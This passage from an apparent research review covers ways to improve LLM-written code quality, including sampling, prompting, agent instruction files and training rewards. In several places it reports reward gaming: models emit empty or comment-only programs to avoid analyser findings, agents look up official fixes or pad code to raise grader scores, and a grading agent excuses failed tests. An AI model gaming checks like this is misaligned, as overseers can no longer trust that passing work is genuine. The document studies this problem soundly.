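| Best-of-four | 15.3 | 7.26 | 4.73 | 78.2% |
| Margin of error | ±1.8 | ±0.26 | ±0.08 | ±5.4 |

The first column favours best-of-four and the analyser loop because its counts come from SonarQube, which takes in reports from the same three analysers that the ranking rule and the loop use. The other columns are independent of those analysers. The judge, which rates readability and maintainability, is Opus 5.5 itself. The last column comes from CWEval, a benchmark that tests whether small programs both work and are secure.

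With BaxBench added, there are four independent measures on four models, so Kadam could compare each technique with best-of-four 16 times:

| Technique | Clearly better than best-of-four | Clearly worse | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality instruction | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Planning first | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Self-refinement | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Analyser loop | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Reviewing agent | 3 | 4 | 9 |
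| Retrieval | 3 | 4 | 9 |

Kadam concludes that best-of-four matched or beat each of these techniques in at least 13 of the 16 comparisons. That count is correct, but it treats every unclear result as favouring best-of-four. By the same rule, the reviewing agent and retrieval matched or beat best-of-four in 12 of 16, which is close to a draw. The evidence against quality instructions and self-refinement is much stronger. Human raters did not clearly distinguish any of the techniques from best-of-four. The largest difference in their average ratings was 0.19 points out of 5, with a margin of error of about 0.26.

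The budgets were also less equal than they look. The three techniques that revise a draft often stopped early and used about 60% of their calls on average, while best-of-four used all of its calls. Kadam matched the budgets by calls rather than tokens, so a short critique counted as much as a whole program.

Best-of-four sampling tests whether a model can already write cleaner code without added advice. The model answers the plain prompt four times, and software selects one of the answers. For Opus 5.5, this removed more than a quarter of the maintainability issues and raised the judge's score from 4.30 to 4.73, so the model was already producing cleaner programs some of the time. A pass-or-fail reward doesn't encourage the model to produce them more often, but this experiment can't show that such a reward caused the model's habit of writing less maintainable code.

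However, when best-of-n chose programs by their warnings, the pass rate on HumanEval+ fell for both Gemma models as the number of samples grew. This is probably because a program with a missing feature has less code to trigger warnings. If it still passes the examples in the task, the ranking rule may place it above a complete program, and drawing more samples makes such a program more likely to appear.

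### Fewer warnings, but not better code

The analyser loop cut maintainability issues per 1,000 lines by over 60% on every model, far more than best-of-four did. Yet the judge scored the loop's code 0.17 to 0.54 points lower than best-of-four's on all four models, and a second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also rated it lower on three of them. The first judge still rated the loop's code above a single answer on three of the four models.

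A small example shows how warnings can disappear without much benefit to a reader. Pylint complains when a function has no description:

```python
def adjust(amount):
    return amount * 1.2
```

A model can satisfy it with one line:

```python
def adjust(amount):
    """Adjust the amount."""
    return amount * 1.2
```

The warning is gone, but a newcomer still can't tell whether 1.2 is a tax, a markup or a safety margin. Kadam's review includes a more serious case. In a user study of a repair tool called CORE, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied the analyser CodeQL.

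The loop may also break working code, even though it keeps a revision only if the public tests pass. On HumanEval+, three models had pass rates 5 to 10 points lower with the loop than with a single answer, while gpt-oss-120b had a higher one. Those losses did not appear on problems from programming contests held after 1 July 2026, which no model could have seen in training. But on DeepSWE, the benchmark of repository tasks, Opus 5.5's score fell from 75.2% with a single run to 66.2% with the loop. Planning, self-refinement and retrieval also lowered its score there by 7 to 8 points.

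### Sixty-six published techniques

Kadam then tested 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. For most families of technique, Kadam chose the five most cited and five recent ones with the largest reported gains. Ten of the 66 involve further training. Before the comparison, Kadam checked each implementation against a published result where possible. Of the 52 that could be checked, 48 came within 5% of the published result.

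Compared with a single answer, 51 of the 66 techniques improved every measure of the quality they targeted. Compared with best-of-n at about four calls, only CodeChain was better on its main measure by more than the margin of error, while 22 techniques were worse and 43 showed no clear difference. Even CodeChain's result may be luck. If none of the techniques differed from best-of-n, each would still have a 2.5% chance of appearing clearly better, so the expected number that would appear better by chance is 1.65 (66 × 0.025).

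This is strong evidence that many reported gains come from extra calls, but weaker evidence about maintainability. Only 15 of the techniques aimed at maintainability, and Kadam measured them mainly by Pylint score. That comparison favoured best-of-n, which picks its programs partly by Pylint warnings. The comparison was fairer for the 29 security techniques. Of these, 23 produced fewer detector warnings than best-of-n, but only six had a higher share of programs that both worked and were secure.

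The number of calls also varied, from one for most of the trained models to about eight for teams of agents. When Kadam compared each family with best-of-n at a similar number of calls, 19 techniques did better on every target measure, instead of 16. These counts do not account for the margin of error.

### Asking once

The quality instruction's own effect can be seen only with a single call, because with four calls the ranking rule also improves the results. With a single call, the instruction raised the number of maintainability issues on every model, by 4.0 to 7.1 per 1,000 lines. The programs were also 9% to 14% longer, so the number of issues per program rose proportionally more. Planning before coding also raised the density of issues on every model. Cognitive complexity hardly changed, and the judges found little or no improvement.

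In Kadam's maintainability tasks, every prompt already contained the benchmark's own requirement, such as a rule about naming or function length, so even the "single answer" came from a model that had been asked for quality. The experiment therefore measured what a second, more general request adds, and it doesn't show that asking for quality is useless. The gap between asking and not asking at all could be larger.

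CWEval's tasks contain no security hints, so they come closer to that test. With the instruction, the share of programs that both worked and were secure fell by 1 to 9 points on three models and rose by 11 points on Gemma 4 31B. On LSCBench, by contrast, one sentence about security helped three of four models a great deal. Those tasks came from real projects with known vulnerabilities, so there may have been more problems that a reminder could help fix.

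### Why a prompt worked on SlopCodeBench

The anti-slop prompt substantially reduced both erosion and verbosity on SlopCodeBench, which seems to contradict Kadam's result. The two experiments differ in at least four ways, any of which could explain the apparent contradiction.

The baseline prompt on SlopCodeBench asked only for a program that met the specification. The anti-slop prompt was the first to mention quality, so it had more potential to improve the code.

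The SlopCodeBench tasks were also longer. Most of Kadam's tasks need one short program, which leaves little opportunity to write a 200-line function or copy a block five times. On SlopCodeBench, an agent writes a whole tool and extends it up to seven times. It also works in many steps, so it can reread and reorganise its code during a single run.

The wording also differed, since Kadam's instruction named a general quality while Orlanski and colleagues listed particular habits to avoid. A model can act on "no trivial wrappers" more easily than on "maintainable". Orlanski and colleagues' two prompts contain the same list of bad habits, but only the anti-slop prompt also says "No god functions/classes", meaning ones that do too much, which is almost exactly the fault that erosion measures. The other prompt, which made the agent plan first, cut erosion by about 15% to 40%, less than the anti-slop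 prompt did for each model. The prompts differ in other ways too, so this comparison at most suggests that naming a specific fault helps reduce it.

Finally, the measures differ. When a model responds to a request for quality by adding checks and documentation, Pylint and SonarQube have more code to flag. The anti-slop prompt discourages such additions, and the verbosity score improves without them. Each result may partly reflect how well the prompt matched the measure.

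Nobody has yet compared the anti-slop prompt with best-of-n on SlopCodeBench. A single run there involves many calls, and the two quality prompts raised its cost by 12% on average. Choosing the least eroded of several plain runs might work as well, but it would cost several times as much, so a specific prompt could be better value for long tasks. However, Sun and colleagues found that prompting for one quality often worsened another.

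### Standing instructions in real projects

Many developers now keep their instructions in a file such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which a coding agent reads at the start of each session. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, examined whether agents follow these instructions. They collected 621 versions of these files and 6,541 agent-written commits from 268 repositories, then had a language model turn the instructions into scripts that check commits.

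The researchers could test 2,053 instructions against at least one relevant commit. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to. The median was 100%, meaning perfect compliance with at least half of the instructions, but many of the others were never followed. This split may partly come from small samples, because an instruction with one relevant commit can score only 0% or 100%.

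The exact rate is uncertain because the scripts make errors. In a manual check, 71% of the sampled scripts matched what the instruction required. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the file as the rule itself, which makes agents look less compliant than they are. Other scripts pass a commit by default when they find nothing relevant, which makes agents look more compliant. The study also has no commits from the same projects without the file for comparison, so agents may have done some of what the file asks anyway.

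The study covers only instructions that a script can check from the code, such as where to put a new file or how to name a test. A script can't check from the code whether the agent ran the linter, and a request to keep the design simple is too vague to check this way. A project doesn't have to rely on the agent to follow rules that a script can check, because it can run the script on every commit and reject commits that fail.

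## Attempts to reward code quality in training

Training experiments can give some evidence of where a model's coding habits came from, because researchers can change the reward and see whether the code changes. Prompts, feedback loops and sampling can't show this, since they leave the model unchanged.

The most direct way to test how training on tests alone affects code quality is to compare a model's code before and after that training, but few researchers have published such a comparison. Kadam reviewed 124 studies that train models to improve code quality, and only 15 measured any quality other than the one they targeted. Developers who train on tests tend to report measures other than code quality. For example, Kim and colleagues tracked FrogNano's solve rate, output length and tool use over five rounds of training, and warned only in general terms that such agents may make overly broad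 edits or introduce security flaws.

### Before and after training on tests

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method called REAL. The researchers trained three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder with different rewards, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. In one version, the reward depended only on the share of tests that a program passed.

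There were three sets of tasks. For database queries and for a mixture of 17 security weaknesses, a detector checked whether a user's input could reach a dangerous operation without a safeguard. For algorithmic problems, the static analyser MyPy checked for maintainability faults such as missing type annotations, which state what kind of value a function takes or returns. The table shows the results of training on tests alone.

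| Tasks | Model size (parameters) | Working programs, before and after | Programs with no findings, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.5 billion | 41.2% → 77.6% | 54.1% → 4.7% |
| Database queries | 3 billion | 60.0% → 85.9% | 45.9% → 8.2% |
| Database queries | 7 billion | 64.7% → 87.1% | 88.2% → 5.9% |
| Mixed weaknesses | 0.5 billion | 12.8% → 73.2% | 36.0% → 14.0% |
| Mixed weaknesses | 3 billion | 28.0% → 76.8% | 33.5% → 28.0% |
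| Mixed weaknesses | 7 billion | 29.9% → 78.0% | 39.0% → 34.8% |
| Algorithmic problems | 0.5 billion | 19.7% → 25.0% | 21.8% → 17.3% |
| Algorithmic problems | 3 billion | 49.9% → 56.1% | 14.1% → 14.6% |
| Algorithmic problems | 7 billion | 59.0% → 66.7% | 15.8% → 15.0% |

On database queries, the largest model wrote code with no findings for 75 of the 85 test tasks before training and for 5 afterwards. The share also fell steeply in the two smaller models, as one would expect if the tests penalised safe code.

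Safe queries could still pass the tests, however. When the reward also counted security, the largest model wrote 73 working programs, one fewer than with tests alone, and all 85 of its programs were free of findings. At the start of training, 50 of 75 safe programs worked, compared with 5 of 10 unsafe ones. These starting figures don't foreshadow the collapse, though comparisons across tasks can mislead and the link between safety and passing may have changed during training. The detector may also exaggerate the collapse, because the researchers designed it to miss as little as possible, which meant accepting more false alarms.

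The two larger models solved more of the algorithmic problems after training, but the share of programs in which MyPy found no issues hardly changed. These results are consistent with the simpler claim that tests do not reward quality.

### Adding analyser findings to the reward

REAL itself combines both signals:

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

Quality is 1 if the detector or MyPy finds nothing and 0 otherwise, and a program that cannot run gets −1. These are the results for the largest model on the algorithmic problems:

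| Method | Working | No findings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Prompt asking for maintainable code | 56.5% | 23.1% | 16.0% |
| Training on clean worked examples | 52.6% | 86.9% | 46.6% |
| Reward for tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Reward for quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Reward for both | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

The combined reward raised the share of clean programs far more than a prompt did, without reducing the number of working programs. This is good evidence that the reward can change how a model writes, but weaker evidence about maintainability, because Yao and colleagues measured the result with the same analyser they used to compute the reward. A model can satisfy much of what MyPy checks by annotating every function, which helps a reader but doesn't improve the program's structure.

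Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, used a broader measure and asked people to check the result. Their tool gives each finding a weight by severity, from 0.5 for a remark to 10 for a critical fault. If W is the sum of the weights, the quality score is 1/(1 + W). The full reward is:

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × share of tests passed + 0.5/(1 + W)

The format term is 1 when the answer is a single, properly marked block of code. Three small models were trained on 200 Python problems, once with the quality term and once without it.

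| Model | Quality score, without and with the term | Tests passed, without and with the term |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 56.7% → 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 60.1% → 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 30.5% → 21.7% |

The paper concludes that quality improved without any loss of correctness, but OLMo's pass rate fell by almost nine points. For Qwen, human raters who did not know which model wrote each program preferred the quality-trained model's program in 78.6% of 159 pairs, which supports the tool's scores. However, that model also passed more tests, so the raters may partly have been choosing programs that worked.

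Some work rewards clean code for reasons other than maintainability. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) uses Pylint's score as a reward on the grounds that the properties it covers often go with correct, robust code.

### How a combined reward can favour broken code

A quality term can outweigh the tests. This function should add up a list of prices but returns the number of items instead:

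```python
def total(prices: list[float]) -> float:
    """Return the total of the prices."""
    return float(len(prices))
```

Under Robeyns and Aitchison's formula, a program that fails every test but has no findings from the analyser earns 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.70. A program that passes every test but has three low-severity findings earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5/4 = 0.625. If a group contains four programs of each kind, GRPO gives the failing programs an advantage of +1 and the passing ones −1. One medium-severity finding, with a weight of 2.5, is also enough to make a passing program score lower than a failing program with no findings.

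If the quality score ranges from 0 to 1, the developer can ensure that a working program outscores a clean one that fails every test by giving the tests more weight than quality. REAL averages the two signals, so a clean program that fails every test ties with a fully working one that has a single finding. A penalty for each finding is riskier because the total has no limit. Qwen3-235B's correct solutions to hard LiveCodeBench problems average about 14 Pylint findings. If each finding subtracted 0.1, such a program would score 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, which is lower than the zero an empty file would score.

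A safer design counts quality only for programs that pass:

reward = R × (0.5 + 0.5/(1 + W))

Here R is 1 if the program passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. The broken function now scores 0, the working program with three findings scores 0.625, and a clean working program scores 1. A failing program can't score higher than a passing one, however clean its code is.

Kim and colleagues used this kind of gate to make FrogNano less wordy. A successful run earned a reward of 1 if it used up to N tokens, and 1 − α ln(n/N) if it used a larger number, n. Failed runs earned nothing, so the agent could not gain by giving up early. The penalty covered everything the agent wrote, including its reasoning, so it did not measure the quality of the patch.

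GRPO can still change the balance a developer intended between correctness and quality, because it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a minor fault lowers a passing program's reward from 1 to 0.99. In a group of eight with four failures, two clean passes and two passes with the fault, the advantages are −1.00, +1.01 and +0.99 respectively, so the fault hardly matters. If all eight programs pass and four have the fault, the advantages are +1 for the clean programs and −1 for the others, so training penalizes the fault as strongly as it penalizes a wrong answer in the first group.

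If the analyser is wrong about the fault, its mistake is amplified in the same way. Kim and colleagues dropped every group in which all runs passed, even when the runs differed in length. This avoids the amplification but loses a chance to compare working solutions.

### Gaming the quality signal

When a reward depends on one automated measure of quality, models tend to learn to score well on that measure without necessarily writing better code. Kadam's review describes models that wrote trivial code to avoid an analyser's warnings, and its main example is REAL. In REAL's early experiments with no reward for passing tests, the model produced empty programs or only comments, which gave the analyser nothing to flag. The smallest model showed a similar pattern on the algorithmic problems when it was rewarded for quality alone. The analyser found no problems in 99.8% of its programs, but only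 4.4% worked, down from 19.7%.

The largest model fell only from 59.0% to 56.5%, so a collapse is not inevitable. Still, every reinforcement learning method in the review that avoided a collapse rewarded correctness as well as quality.

Kadam's own experiment used the strictest pairing, a reward of 1 only if a program passed its tests and had no findings. This avoids rewarding trivial code, but a working program with one minor warning earns the same zero as a program that fails its tests. Kadam trained two Gemma 4 models with GRPO and this reward, then compared them with the original models. Each model wrote four programs per task, and the same rule picked one.

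| Measure | Gemma 4 31B, before and after | Gemma 4 26B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 19.2 → 12.9 | 20.7 → 14.0 |
| Cognitive complexity | 8.86 → 8.39 | 9.91 → 9.37 |
| Judge's score, out of 5 | 4.48 → 4.51 | 4.27 → 4.44 |
| Passed on HumanEval+ | 94.0% → 88.3% | 86.4% → 92.9% |
| Passed on new contest problems | 29.1% → 28.1% | 24.1% → 22.8% |
| Passed on repository tasks (DeepSWE) | 15.5% → 13.7% | 10.2% → 10.3% |

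The number of issues flagged by the analysers fell by about a third, well beyond the margin of error. There was no clear change in complexity or in human ratings, and the judge's score rose clearly only for the smaller model. The pass rate on HumanEval+ rose for one model and fell for the other, while the changes on newer problems were within the margin of error. The models had evidently learned to avoid what the analysers flag, but there was little sign of a wider improvement. Kadam did not train a copy on tests alone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the quality condition from that of further training.

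Rewarding quality only in programs that pass the tests does not prevent this kind of gaming, because a program can pass by special-casing the tested inputs, and an analyser may find nothing wrong with it.

### Language models as graders

A language model can judge things that no analyser covers, such as whether a change belongs where the agent put it, but a developer has to ask it to. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, trained ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B on runs that a second model had steered. At each point the agent proposed several continuations, and the second model chose one using four written criteria and the official fix. A run entered the training data only if its final patch passed the tests.

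This raised the pass rate more than selecting runs by tests alone did. However, the four criteria covered the agent's workflow, the information it gained, its planning and its errors, but not the design of the patch.

*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) excludes design more explicitly. Its instructions for writing grading criteria forbid separate criteria for repeated code, helper functions, comments or clean-up, unless differences in these create a risk in the program's behaviour. That may make sense for a method that predicts whether a run will earn its final reward, but it means a detailed grader can still ignore maintainability.

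*The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team, compares several graders for coding agents. It argues that a good grader must be practical to run at training scale, reflect what the user wants, and stay reliable as the model learns to exploit it. None of the graders met all three requirements.

| Grader | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Developers can run them on huge numbers of tasks | Some did not match the task, and agents found shortcuts such as looking up the official fix |
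| Model that reads code and screenshots | Covers appearance and layout | Agents wrote ever longer code to raise their scores |
| Model that watches a web page in use | Checks what happens when a user clicks | Misses qualities such as how natural an animation feels |
| Users' replies | Come from the people who wanted the work | 77% were neutral and only 3.5% positive |
| Agent that examines a whole project | Can handle an open-ended specification | Sometimes repaired the code before grading it, or excused failed tests |

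In training with tests, the team added a monitor that penalised shortcuts. Across three benchmarks, it cut the share of attempts that passed with the help of a shortcut from 28.6% to 0.6% and raised the share that passed without one from 40.2% to 60.5%. The monitor checks how the agent reached its patch, so a clumsy patch that passes without a shortcut still earns full reward.

The second grader's results suggest that a model can't reliably score code quality just by reading the code. It ranked eight models in nearly the same order as human annotators did, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons, which reinforcement learning depends on. When the team used such graders to reward agents for building web pages, the agents padded their code. The grader that operated the page in a browser also received the source code, but it didn't lead to padding because its score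 depended on how the page behaved. Its score would therefore be a poor measure of how well the agent had organised the code behind a working page.

The agent that examined whole projects could in principle judge their structure, but the team refined its instructions according to how well its scores matched each project's original tests. With the best instructions, it picked the version with the highest test score 67% of the time. A model trained on 9,139 examples chosen by the agent scored 23.5, compared with 21.6 for one trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples. These results show that the agent can stand in for tests where none exist, but not that it can tell a maintainable project from one that merely works.

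### Preferences, merges and later changes

The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) recommends scoring subjective qualities such as readability with reward models trained on human preferences. Such a model learns from people's comparisons to predict which of two programs a person would choose, and its prediction becomes the reward. However, it may learn to reward a simpler feature, such as length. Kadam cites a study of general preference training in which a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement, and found no study of code that controlled for length.

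Kadam also trained the Gemma models on preference pairs built without human judgments. Each pair contained two passing programs, and the one with fewer findings was the preferred answer. Issues per 1,000 lines fell from 19.2 to 15.1 for one model and from 20.7 to 16.7 for the other. The judge's score hardly changed for the larger model (4.48 to 4.51) and fell slightly for the smaller one (4.27 to 4.19).

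Another difficulty is that good and bad versions of a program may differ in only a few tokens, such as the call that makes a database query safe. A method that compares whole programs spreads the training signal over every line. Several security researchers whose work is covered in Kadam's review therefore train models only on the parts that differ.

A developer could instead train a reward model on merge decisions to predict whether a maintainer would accept a patch. This would cover conventions and scope as well as readability, but the labels would be noisy. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. Some merged code also gets little scrutiny, as at the firm that doubled its pull requests.

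Rewards for later changes would avoid asking anyone's opinion. If an agent has to complete k requests in a row on the same program, the reward could be:

reward = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₖ

Each R is 1 if the program passes the tests after that request, so a design that makes later requests fail loses the whole reward. The difficulty is that the effect is small. Patel and colleagues found that agents succeeded about 4 to 8 percentage points less often when they extended agent-written code. If one design leads to success 60% of the time and another 55%, a researcher would need roughly 1,500 attempts with each to detect the difference reliably. Training can accumulate weak evidence over many tasks, but every attempt would involve several requests and therefore take more compute.

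### What laboratories say about their training

When OpenAI introduced codex-1 in 2025, it said it had trained the model to follow human style and pull-request preferences. The announcement doesn't give the reward formula, so outsiders can't tell how much weight style had relative to passing tests.

Tests play the central role in more detailed accounts from 2026. FrogNano and Mellum 2 both learned from automatically checked rewards, and FrogNano runs that were correct but hit a limit received partial credit. For web pages, the Qwen Team also used the grader that operates a page in a browser in the full training of Qwen3.7-Max.

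In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes quality as an unsolved part of the reward for ordinary repository work. A bug fix may repair the cause or only hide the symptom, and both can pass the tests and earn the same reward. The paper lists a reward that can tell them apart as a task for future research.
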